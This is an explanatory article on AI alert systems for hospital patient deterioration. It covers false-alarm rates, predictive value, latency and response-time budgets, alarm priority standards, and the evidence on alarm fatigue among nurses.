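# Alert timing, escalation and alarm fatigue in AI monitoring of hospital patients

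## How AI monitoring works in a hospital and why most alerts are false

Hospital patients sometimes get worse quickly, which clinicians call deterioration. Researchers usually count it as an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a death. Warning signs commonly appear hours before such events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. But on general wards, staff have traditionally measured vital signs such as heart rate, breathing and blood pressure by hand every four hours, so a change that begins just after one round can go unseen until the next. Hospitals use AI monitoring to shorten this delay. Software analyzes each patient's data day and night and alerts a clinician when it finds possible signs of danger.

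Bedside devices had alarms long before hospitals had AI. An alarm signals that a measurement is out of range or that the device itself has a problem. An alert is a message from software, including AI models, that prompts a clinician to check on a patient.

### Who responds

On a general ward, each nurse looks after several patients with help from care assistants. The physicians responsible for those patients usually cover many others and may be elsewhere in the building. An intensive care unit (ICU) has far more staff per patient and monitors heart rhythm continuously. Some hospitals also have stepdown units, which provide a level of care between the two. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes stepdown patients as stable but still needing close monitoring.

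When a ward patient gets worse, the staff can call a rapid response team. These critical care staff come to the bedside, assess the patient, start treatment and help decide whether the patient should move to the ICU. Hospitals think of this system as detection and response, and AI monitoring adds only to detection. Unless the hospital also hires people, the same staff answer the extra alerts.

### Three kinds of system

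Some AI software checks the alarms that bedside monitors already produce. Monitors in intensive care are designed to be highly sensitive so that they don't miss dangerous heart rhythms such as ventricular tachycardia, which is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can lead to sudden cardiac death if it continues. Because the monitors are so sensitive, a patient can set one off by moving in bed or brushing their teeth, and as many as 90% of alarms are false, according to UCSF School of Nursing's *Catching Cardiac Danger Earlier and More Accurately*.

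*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) describes a model that classifies each ventricular tachycardia alarm as true or false from the ten seconds of signal before it. A loose electrode can produce a trace that looks just like the dangerous rhythm, but it doesn't affect the patient's blood flow. The researchers therefore trained the network both to classify the alarm and to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure wave, using a simple physical model of the circulation. This penalized reliance on electrical patterns that had no counterpart in the blood flow. On test recordings, the model kept 95.8% of the true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true.

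Those recordings came from a single public benchmark of 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, and only 36% of them included arterial pressure. A checker of this kind also introduces the risk of silencing a real alarm. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, which uses the same benchmark, Syed and Yasaei (2026) warn that this can delay recognition of a dangerous rhythm, so their software can also defer a doubtful case for review. Their system is a research tool that isn't connected to a hospital, and the UCSF team likewise describes real-time use as its next challenge.

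Other models, such as the Epic Deterioration Index used by hundreds of US hospitals, work from the electronic health record. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the index's use at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 31 measures from the record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, the patient's nurse and physician both receive an alert, with instructions to meet briefly and go through a checklist of possible causes. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the index's highest-risk band starts at 60, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and those alerts go directly to the rapid response team, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

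Some record-scoring models screen for only one condition, most often sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals have used many of these tools without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). MedCity News (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bayesian Health became the first company to receive FDA clearance for continuous AI sepsis monitoring.

A score calculated from a patient's record is only as current as the data in it, and staff often enter data late or inconsistently. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterioration model that uses 97 variables and generally reuses the last value when a new one is missing. Even when a model updates its score frequently, the score may therefore be based on old data.

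Wearable and room sensors avoid this problem by taking their own measurements. Houston Methodist, a Texas health system, has introduced an adhesive chest patch in about 2,700 beds outside intensive care. The patch continuously records heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, 2026). Room systems use cameras or similar devices to follow movement. Emory Healthcare in Georgia uses a sensor that measures distance with light to detect movements that come before a patient gets out of bed. The founder of the company that makes the sensor estimates that it gives 30 to 60 seconds of warning before some patients rise (Health Data Management, *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals*, 2026), and a nurse has to reach the room in that time to prevent a fall.

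### From a change in the patient to treatment

In the Houston system, many steps lie between a problem and its treatment. For example, a patient there might develop pneumonia after an operation and start to breathe faster.

The patch measures the faster breathing and sends the reading through a wireless hub in the room to the vendor's servers. Software compares the reading with set limits, currently 8 to 27 breaths and 50 to 120 heartbeats a minute. A record-scoring system would calculate the risk score at this point. The breathing rate is above the limit, so an alert appears on a dashboard in a central operations room.

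A technician there has to notice the alert, look at the patient's other information, and either dismiss the alert or pass it to an intensive care nurse who works remotely. That nurse contacts the bedside nurse or, if the case looks serious, calls the hospital's emergency response team. The clinician who goes to the patient has to check blood oxygen and blood pressure, which the patch does not measure, before deciding what is wrong. Treatment starts after that, and antibiotics take more time to work.

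Each of these steps can add delay. Latency is the time from the change in the patient to the alert reaching a person, here the technician. Response time runs from that point until a clinician assesses the patient. Latency, response time and the treatment itself must all fit within the response window, which runs from when the danger is first detectable to the last moment when treatment can still prevent the harm.

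### Measuring whether alerts are right

Three measures describe how often a system is right. In *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used 763 alarms that experts had already labeled to test another checker of ventricular tachycardia alarms.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software kept the alarm | 176 | 77 | 253 |
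| Software dismissed the alarm | 51 | 459 | 510 |
| Total | 227 | 536 | 763 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events for which the system raises an alert. Here it is 176 out of 227, or 78%, so the software would have silenced the alarms for 51 real arrhythmias. Specificity is the share of non-events for which the system raises no alert, which here is 459 out of 536, or 86%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. The software kept 253 alarms, of which 176 were true, so the value is 70%.

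A nurse who receives an alert experiences the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also on how common the event is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [(sensitivity × frequency) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

In this test 30% of the alarms were true, which is a high proportion. If only one in a thousand had been true, the software's positive predictive value would have dropped from 70% to about 0.5%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

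An alert can also be accurate but nonactionable, meaning that it does not call for treatment or consultation. A false alert misreports the patient's state or predicts an event that never happens. The Houston patch has produced both kinds. In rare cases it counted the two sounds of a single heartbeat as two beats and reported double the true heart rate. It also raised overnight alerts for slow breathing that was real but clinically insignificant, so the hospital lowered the limit from 11 breaths a minute to 8. The technicians in Houston dismiss about half of all alerts. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) links both false and nonactionable alarms to alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear too many alarms respond more slowly or not at all.

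### An example ward

A patient on a general ward is unlikely to deteriorate on any given day. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate at 0.02 events per patient-day, or one for every 50 days of patient care. At that rate, a ward with 30 patients would see about four deteriorations a week.

Now suppose this ward installs a model that scores every patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. That makes 2,880 scores a day for the ward. Suppose also that the model is good. It catches 80% of deteriorations, and only 1% of its scores are wrongly above the threshold that triggers an alert.

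- **True alerts:** 80% of 0.6 is 0.48 a day, or about one every two days.
- **False alerts:** 1% of 2,880 is about 29 a day.
- **Positive predictive value:** 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 28.8) is 1.6%.

The staff would get an alert about every 50 minutes around the clock, with 60 false alerts for each true one. This would happen even with a specificity of 99%, because the model has 2,880 chances a day to give a false alert and fewer than one to give a true one. For half of the alerts to be true, no more than one score in 6,000 could be wrongly above the threshold.

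This deliberately simple calculation counts every false alert separately, so a patient whose score stays high for three hours would add a dozen, but it counts each deterioration that the model catches only once. Real systems usually snooze after an alert, which means they do not repeat it for the same patient for some time. Snoozing greatly reduces the number of alerts, but most of those that remain can still be false.

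*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a model live on 1,005 intensive care patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026, without showing its alerts to staff. The model rescored each patient every 30 minutes and paused for 12 hours after every alert. It caught 73% of 99 critical events between 1 and 24 hours ahead, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing rule-based tool. It raised only 0.21 alerts per patient-day, or about six a day for 30 patients, but just 4% of them were true.

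Clinicians on the same unit met twice a day to name the patients they thought were at high risk. Their warnings were right 10% of the time, but they anticipated only 23% of the events. The comparison is rough because they were looking for a wider range of problems than the model. Still, it suggests that a low positive predictive value is not unique to software and comes largely from the rarity of the events.

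When comparing systems, it also matters whether alerts or admissions are counted. Tweedy and colleagues report positive predictive values of both 4% and 12% for the same model over the same three months. The 12% figure is the share of hospital admissions with at least one alert in which the model caught the patient's first event, so ten false alerts during one admission count as one mistake. A hospital that wants to know what share of its nurses' alerts will be false needs the figure per alert.

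Published accuracy figures can hide how many alerts are false. Researchers often report the C-statistic, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate above one who will not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The C-statistic doesn't account for how rare deterioration is, so Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider it misleading for hospitals deciding whether to adopt a score. They recommend at least two measures, including sensitivity. The eCARTv5 model had a C-statistic of 0.834 across nearly 1.8 million admissions, clearly better than the older scores it was compared with. But 91% of the scores that crossed the lower of its two standard thresholds were not followed by death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

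Raising the threshold helps with false alerts, but at a cost. The results that Churpek and colleagues report for the two thresholds make the exchange plain:

| eCARTv5 threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 out of 100 | 51.8% | 9.0% | 16 hours |
| 97 out of 100 | 38.6% | 14.2% | 5 hours |

Lowering the alert threshold from 97 to 93 detects about a third more deteriorations and adds 11 hours to the typical lead time, which is the time between the alert and the event. Lead times vary widely, however, and at 93 a quarter of them were an hour or less. The lower threshold also raises the number of false positives per true positive from about six to ten. The extra alerts go to the same few nurses, physicians and rapid response staff, who have other patients to look after.

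## Working out how much time there is and where it goes

A lead time of 5 or 16 hours helps only if staff can reach the patient and start treatment within it. A hospital can check this with a simple time budget. An alert can prevent harm only when:

latency + response time + time to start treatment < response window

The third term covers everything between the clinician's assessment and the first treatment, such as ordering a drug, collecting it from the pharmacy and setting up a drip. A slow-acting treatment shortens the response window, because staff have to start it earlier to prevent the harm.

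Designers can also work backwards from this rule to find the latest useful alert, by subtracting the response time and the time to start treatment from the end of the window. Suppose an infection first becomes detectable at noon and treatment must start by 6 p.m. A clinician takes 30 minutes to reach the bedside, and the examination, the order and the first dose of antibiotics take another 90 minutes. The latest useful alert is at 4 p.m.

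Suppose a patient stops breathing and must get air within five minutes. A nurse needs two minutes to reach the room and one minute to start pushing air into the lungs with a mask and bag, so the alert has to arrive within two minutes. A model that updates its score every 15 minutes will usually miss that limit, however accurate it is.

A model that predicts an event has to give enough lead time for staff to respond and start treatment, which takes two hours in the infection example. A quarter of eCARTv5's alerts at its lower threshold came an hour or less before the patient died or moved to intensive care, so they would have been too late. The share of late alerts is probably higher than that, because the chance to prevent harm often ends before the event.

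The response time in the budget should come from the hospital's own records, covering both typical and slow cases. Umlauf, Bieri and colleagues (2026), in *Hotspot-targeted life support training reduces code blue alarms*, report that the emergency team at a children's hospital in Bern reached patients in a median of two minutes. The same team allows up to 30 minutes for less urgent calls. Nurses often take longer to answer ordinary alarms than a dedicated team takes to answer a colleague's call.

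### Ventricular fibrillation

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and blood stops flowing. Cell damage begins within 60 to 90 seconds. Irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes unless someone starts chest compressions, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The treatment is an electric shock from a defibrillator. The American Heart Association recommends giving it within two minutes of an in-hospital arrest, according to *Epinephrine before defibrillation in patients with shockable in-hospital cardiac arrest*.

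*Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2008) compared patients on either side of the two-minute limit. It covered 6,789 patients with ventricular fibrillation or a ventricular tachycardia too fast to produce a pulse, at 369 hospitals. Among those who received a shock within two minutes, 39.3% survived to leave the hospital, compared with 22.2% of those who waited longer. The median wait was one minute, but 30% of patients waited more than two. Long waits were more common at night and on weekends, in units without monitors and in hospitals with fewer than 250 beds. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, patients with delayed shocks still had about half the odds of survival, but patients whose hearts stop far from a monitor may differ in ways that the adjustment missed.

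Delays are longer outside hospitals, so the effect of each minute is easier to see there. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, followed 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed in front of a witness. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of survival. This is a relative reduction, so ten extra minutes would cut the probability by almost half (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). Later shocks were also less likely to stop the fibrillation, with success falling from 93% of patients treated within 6 minutes to 75% of those treated after 16.

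In children, by contrast, *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* found no link between delay and survival among 477 patients. However, survivors and nonsurvivors both had a median wait of one minute, and about three-quarters of the children received a shock within three minutes, so the study had few long delays to examine. Its margin of error ran from a 6% fall in survival per minute of delay to a 6% rise, so it cannot rule out the Dutch figure.

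In adults, survival appears to fall from the first minutes, and the window for defibrillation has no sharp cutoff. A hospital that adopts the two-minute target has to detect the rhythm, reach the bed, attach the pads and deliver the shock within that time.

### Low oxygen and stopped breathing

A patient who stops breathing lives on the oxygen already stored in the body. Anesthesiologists know roughly how long this lasts because they routinely stop a patient's breathing before inserting a breathing tube. They track oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. After breathing pure oxygen, a healthy adult takes about nine minutes to fall below 80%, according to *Preintubation Machine-Delivered Pressure Support Ventilation With Positive End-Expiratory Pressure*. A child or an obese adult takes three minutes or less. Critically ill patients can drop below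 70% within seconds, according to *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation*. A ward patient who has been breathing ordinary air starts with less stored oxygen, so the longer figures overstate the time available.

These numbers describe oxygen levels and don't directly measure survival, but drowning data give a rough guide to it. *Epidemiology, clinical aspects, and management of pediatric drowning* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people who spent up to 6 minutes under water tended to do better, those who spent more than 10 tended to do badly, and those who spent more than 25 all died. Drowning also fills the lungs with water, so the comparison with hospital patients is loose, but it also suggests a window of minutes.

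Opioid painkillers, a common worry on surgical wards, can weaken or interrupt breathing. Lee, Posner and Domino (2018), in *We Should Focus On “When” As Well As “Whom” to Monitor*, examined 92 malpractice claims over such cases. More than three-quarters involved death or permanent brain damage. In almost a third of the claims, staff discovered the emergency within an hour of the last nursing check, and in 42% within two hours. The timing was unknown in 39 claims, so the true shares could be higher. The claims show that a patient can pass a check and be in mortal danger within an hour, but they can't show how often regular checks work because they leave out patients whom nurses rescued in time.

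Trouble usually starts well before the final collapse, though the collapse itself may be quick. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2023) says research does not support the theoretical possibility that severe breathing problems from opioids come on suddenly. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence* (Weingarten, Deljou and Sprung, 2024) describes the typical pattern as repeated pauses in breathing that begin soon after surgery and continue through the first night. In 62% of the malpractice cases, nurses had noted unusual sleepiness before the emergency.

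The start of the response window therefore depends on what the hospital measures. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen saturation, which can stay normal while breathing fails if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath out, so it detects pauses in breathing directly. A hospital that relies on the oximeter may have only the last few minutes to respond, while one that also tracks breathing or sleepiness can have much longer.

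### Sepsis

Sepsis usually develops over hours. The main treatments are antibiotics and fluids. Laboratory confirmation of the infection can take up to three days, so clinicians have to treat on suspicion.

Early observational studies found that deaths rose the longer patients waited for antibiotics after staff recognized sepsis. Those studies led to strong recommendations for fast treatment, but the link between timing and mortality remains controversial, according to *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*. One difficulty is that clinicians tend to treat obvious cases first, so patients who wait longer often have vaguer symptoms, and their risk of dying may differ for reasons unrelated to the wait.

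A single hourly risk figure also averages over very different patients. According to *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients*, the benefit of early antibiotics is clearest in septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, and weaker in patients without shock. Unnecessary antibiotics can damage the kidneys, cause a serious bowel infection and encourage resistant bacteria. A vendor will therefore probably overstate the benefit of its alerts if it multiplies one hourly risk by the hours saved for every patient who triggers an alert.

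The current international guideline from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) sets time limits by the likelihood of sepsis and the presence of shock:

| Patient | Antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Possible, probable or definite septic shock | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
| Probable or definite sepsis without shock | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
| Possible sepsis without shock | After a rapid investigation, within 3 hours of first suspicion if the concern persists |
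| Infection unlikely, no shock | Hold off and keep monitoring closely |

The panel rated the evidence for all four as very low certainty. Specialists disagree about how much the 2026 edition changed. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit in Minnesota, told CHEST Physician that the panel had "backed off a bit" from the one-hour rule. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* describes the timing recommendations as largely unchanged from the previous edition.

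The third row matters most for AI alerts. Many patients who trigger a sepsis alert turn out not to have sepsis, so when a patient's blood pressure is normal, sepsis will often be only a possibility, and three hours is a more realistic limit than one.

These limits start at recognition or first suspicion, so they cover the response and the treatment but not the latency beforehand. A hospital could give every patient antibiotics within 50 minutes of recognition and still be late if recognition took six hours. Monitoring software can shorten the time to recognition, but the hospital has to decide whether an alert counts as first suspicion or the clock starts only when a clinician agrees with it.

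### Deterioration over hours on a ward

Many ward patients get worse more gradually, from causes that nobody has identified yet. There is better evidence that staff have time to help these patients than there is of how much time they have. *Pulse oximetry-derived respiratory rate in general care floor patients* cites an investigation in which reviewers judged about 80% of cardiac arrests on general wards to be preventable. That figure could be too high, because reviewers who know that a patient's heart stopped may find the warning signs easier to see than the staff did at the time.

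The same paper cites a finding that three out of four patients had no up-to-date vital signs when the rapid response team arrived. *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, a 2015 review, put the usual interval between ward measurements at 8 to 10 hours at best, at least twice the four-hour routine. Hospitals may therefore be losing much of the time they have to act before anyone checks the patient.

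One hospital tried to recover that time by putting continuous pulse oximeters on all patients after surgery and paging their nurses. Weingarten and colleagues report that emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The study compared results before and after the change, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the improvement. The results suggest that earlier detection helps, but they don't give a survival rate for each hour of delay.

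Without such a rate, a hospital has to estimate the window from less direct evidence. eCARTv5's median lead times of 5 and 16 hours suggest that signs are often present for much of a shift. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests admitting patients with sepsis who need intensive care to the ICU within 6 hours, though the evidence is of low certainty. Planning for a window of a few hours is reasonable for a typical patient, but some will have less than an hour.

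### How the alarm standard ranks urgency

Makers of bedside devices already sort alarms by how soon harm would follow. They use IEC 60601-1-8, the alarm standard for medical electrical equipment from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under its *Subclause 6.1.2*, a manufacturer analyzes the risk behind each alarm and considers mainly how severe the harm would be and how fast it would arrive if nobody acted. The speed falls into one of three categories:

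| Onset of harm | Time to injury or death | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seconds to several minutes | Ventricular fibrillation, a stopped heart, extremely low oxygen, failure of a heart-lung machine |
| Prompt | At least several to many minutes | Many other abnormal heart rhythms, high or low blood pressure, mildly low oxygen, a pause in breathing |
| Delayed | Many minutes to hours | Failure of a feeding pump or of a pump that gives maintenance fluids |

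Severity and speed together determine whether an alarm has high, medium or low priority. Manufacturers should generally pick the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. They should keep high priority for the few conditions that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes.

An amendment to the standard (IEC, 2020) ties each alarm priority to the clinician's current work. Clinicians should interrupt that work for a high-priority alarm, rearrange it for a medium-priority alarm, and plan what to do later for a low-priority alarm. *When Is an Alarm Not an Alarm?* (O'Brien, 2018) gives dressing changes and line insertions as examples of such work. A nurse changing a dressing should stop for ventricular fibrillation but can finish before dealing with a failed feeding pump.

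The amendment also makes timing part of IEC's definition of an actionable alarm. An alarm is actionable only if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act within the time implied by its priority to prevent harm. A high-priority alarm about a real problem that could safely wait for hours is therefore nonactionable. So is an alarm about something the clinician already knows.

By this reasoning, an alert from a deterioration score that typically gives several hours' warning should not interrupt a nurse the way a cardiac arrest does. Ringing a phone for every such alert would create nonactionable signals even if the model were always right.

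The categories don't fully account for the same event being more urgent in some patients than in others. The standard treats a pause in breathing as prompt unless it is prolonged or oxygen is already extremely low. That fits a healthy adult with several minutes of oxygen in reserve, but not a critically ill patient who can run out within seconds. A hospital may need to raise the alarm's priority for such patients.

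### Recording a time to respond for every alarm

Chemical plants and refineries go further and record a time limit for each alarm. Their standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers describe how the chemical company Solvay applied it at a plant in Pasadena, Texas. Operators there had so many unnecessary alarms that the plant had left the alarm horn off. Most alarms had the highest priority by default.

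A team of operators and engineers reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months. For each one, they recorded the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time allowed to respond. Operators can now bring up this information on screen when an alarm sounds. The review cut the number of alarms by 84%, and the plant turned the horn back on.

A hospital could keep the same kind of record for each type of AI alert. The entry for slow breathing after surgery might list opioids as the likely cause and stopped breathing as the consequence. The action would be to wake the patient and check their breathing, with a time limit of a few minutes. If the staff can't name an action or a time limit, the alert probably shouldn't go to a nurse.

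Process engineers also count the time after the action. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) allows about ten minutes for an operator to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover, so it sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. The same reasoning applies to nurses, because a response time measured on a quiet shift no longer holds when a second alert arrives while the nurse is still dealing with the first.

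The exact numbers don't transfer to hospitals, because a plant operator sits at a console and can often act from there, while a nurse has to walk to the bed. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust its targets. Patients also vary more than equipment of the same design, so a hospital should base its limit on the patients who leave staff the least time to respond.

### Where latency comes from

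Latency has five parts: the time until a nurse or sensor takes a new measurement (measurement interval), the time until that measurement enters the record (charting delay), the time until the software's next scheduled update (score refresh), the time to calculate the score (processing) and the time to deliver the alert (delivery).

IEC 60601-1-8 groups them into two delays, defined in Subclause 6.4. The alarm condition delay runs from the event in the patient until the system detects it. It includes the time between measurements and any time the software spends checking that a reading is real. The alarm signal generation delay runs from detection to the start of the signal. It is usually too short to matter on a bedside monitor, but it can matter when the signal travels through a paging system or a network.

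Under these definitions, the delay that a manufacturer reports for a pause in breathing or a stopped heart excludes the time that breathing or heartbeat must be absent before the event counts. If a device defines a pause as 30 seconds without a breath, a reported delay of 5 seconds means that the patient has gone 35 seconds without breathing.

The timing also stops when the signal starts, even if nobody has noticed it. IEC distinguishes systems that confirm each step of an alarm's delivery from systems that only pass on information and don't guarantee that it arrives. A hospital can't plan on a dependable delivery time with the second type. The delay can grow if the first recipient is busy and the alert has to go to someone else.

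In the example ward from the previous section, nurses measure vital signs every four hours and the model updates every 15 minutes. A patient can start to get worse at any point between two rounds, so the average wait for the next reading is half the interval, or two hours. Similarly, the wait for the model to update adds an average of 7.5 minutes. Suppose also that nurses enter readings within 20 minutes, the calculation takes half a minute and delivery takes one minute.

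| Part of latency | Average (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement interval | 120 | 240 |
| Charting delay | 10 | 20 |
| Score refresh | 7.5 | 15 |
| Processing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 139 | 276.5 |

The measurement interval accounts for 86% of the average delay of 139 minutes. Buying faster computers and updating the score every minute would save about seven minutes. Between two rounds the model produces 16 scores, and 15 of them use the same vital signs as the one before. Those 15 can reflect a new laboratory result, but not a change in breathing that nobody has measured.

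Measuring every hour would save 90 minutes, but the nurses on a 30-bed ward would have to take 720 sets of vital signs a day instead of 180. A wearable sensor that feeds the model directly would remove almost all of the first two delays, leaving a delay of about nine minutes. The 15-minute refresh would then cause most of that delay, so faster updates would be worth paying for.

Some alerts can also arrive too late even when the average latency is within the limit. In the infection example, an alert was useful only if it arrived within four hours of the problem first being detectable, and the average latency was 2 hours and 19 minutes. If a patient starts to get worse just after a round, the wait for the next reading alone takes nearly four hours. The other parts of the latency add 19 minutes on average, so about 8% of patients (19 ÷ 240) would get an alert after the limit.

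This calculation assumes that every round catches the problem. Weingarten and colleagues cite a simulation in which nurses woke the patient first in 96% of assessments. Waking a patient can end the pauses in breathing for a while, so the reading looks normal. If each round has only a 50% chance of catching the problem, the average wait for a useful reading rises from two hours to six. But between rounds, nurses often notice that a patient looks unwell and take an extra reading, which shortens the wait. A hospital can get its true figure by comparing the times of measurement, entry, score and alert in past patients' records.

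### When the window is too short for anyone to respond

Sometimes the response time alone is longer than the window. Faster software can't fix this, because the response would come too late even if the alert were instant. The hospital then has to let a machine act, place a clinician close enough to act at once, or find an earlier sign of danger.

*Subclause 6.1.2* covers the first option for equipment that treats patients. Some hazards develop too fast for an operator to respond in time, even with a well-designed alarm, so automatic protection is "highly desirable, if not essential." The same idea can apply to a patient's heart rhythm. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* points out that even on wards with continuous monitoring, some time passes between a lethal rhythm and human intervention. A fully automatic defibrillator can remove this delay by recognizing the rhythm through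 pads on the chest and delivering the shock itself.

Ali, Bloom and colleagues tested an automated external cardioverter defibrillator in a randomized trial at a veterans' hospital in Georgia (*Automated external cardioverter defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest*, 2008). Of the first 192 patients, 95 wore the device in addition to normal monitoring. One of the 95 developed sustained ventricular tachycardia, and the device gave a shock 17 seconds after the rhythm met its criteria. Elsewhere in the hospital, patients with similar arrests waited an average of 230 seconds.

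That is one event, and the control group had none, so the trial could not compare the two approaches directly. The 230 seconds came from other wards, where a slower response was likely anyway. The automatic shock restored a normal rhythm, but the tachycardia returned after ten seconds, and the researchers had set the device to give only one shock. The patient survived, but a hospital that uses automatic protection still needs staff to come quickly.

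False positives are more serious when a machine acts on them. The device shocked two patients who didn't need it, one of whom was eating an apple. Neither had further complications. But only one of the device's three shocks was correct, a positive predictive value of 33%. That would be better than most of the systems described so far if it were for an alert, but here each error meant an electric shock to a patient with a normal heartbeat. Automatic action therefore needs to be much more accurate than an alert, and it makes most sense when waiting is very likely to be fatal.

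Keeping a clinician close by removes most of the response time. In the Dutch study, some people went into fibrillation when an ambulance crew was already with them. Of those shocked within two minutes, 62% had an organized heart rhythm five seconds after the shock, compared with 28% of people who collapsed without a crew present. In a hospital, keeping a clinician close means moving high-risk patients to intensive care or a stepdown unit, or keeping them longer in the recovery room, where each nurse has one or two patients.

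Hospitals can also prepare ward staff to treat the patient until the team arrives. The Bern hospital trained ward staff to recognize their unit's most common emergencies earlier and to handle them. Its emergency calls fell from 0.58 to 0.21 per 1,000 patient-days. The hospital changed its emergency equipment over the same period and recorded only 65 calls, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

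The remaining option is to raise the alert earlier, which lengthens the window but also flags many patients who would never have come to harm. Weingarten and colleagues describe the PRODIGY study, which continuously monitored the breathing of 1,335 ward patients taking opioids. About 46% had at least one episode of depressed breathing, and staff recognized it in only seven of those 614 patients. Yet only about one in 1,000 patients on general wards after surgery needs an emergency dose of naloxone, which reverses opioids. If those rates held on the same ward, an alert at the first episode would flag about 460 patients for each one who needed the drug.

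Smaller changes to a limit can have a similar effect. In another study that Weingarten and colleagues cite, researchers tested two alarm rules on oximeter recordings from 6,130 ward patients. An alarm set to sound as soon as saturation fell below 88% would have gone off 148 times per patient per day. Lowering the limit to 80% and adding a 15-second delay reduced that to 2.5. The earlier warning would give a nurse more time to help a patient in real danger, but a nurse with five patients would hear 740 alarms a day instead of about 13.

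## What false alarms do to the people who must respond

How quickly staff respond to an alert depends partly on what they have come to expect from it, although the time budget in the previous section treats response time as a figure that a hospital can look up. A nurse who has walked to the same room five times for a loose sensor may not hurry the sixth time. Most of the evidence on this comes from bedside alarms, which hospitals have used for much longer than AI alerts.

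### How many alarms there are

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

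Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six audible types. They could see seven views of the heart's electrical activity, while the bedside screen showed only two, and they could compare these with the patient's blood pressure and oxygen traces. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false, though the share varied widely by type:

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
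| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause in the heartbeat | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Nurses in these units had good reason to run to a ventricular fibrillation alarm but little reason to run to one for a slow ventricular rhythm. The overall figure also depends heavily on one patient, who accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged. This patient's heart signal was weak in most of the views, so the monitor kept missing beats.

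Many of the true alarms required no action. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode of ventricular tachycardia. That left 168 true alarms for this rhythm, and only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. The monitors raised 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms in a month, and about one in 300 signaled an emergency of this kind.

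Other hospitals report better figures. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) collected 24 observational studies and found that the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. The only children's ward with a figure reported 1%. Researchers defined and measured this share in very different ways, which explains part of the spread.

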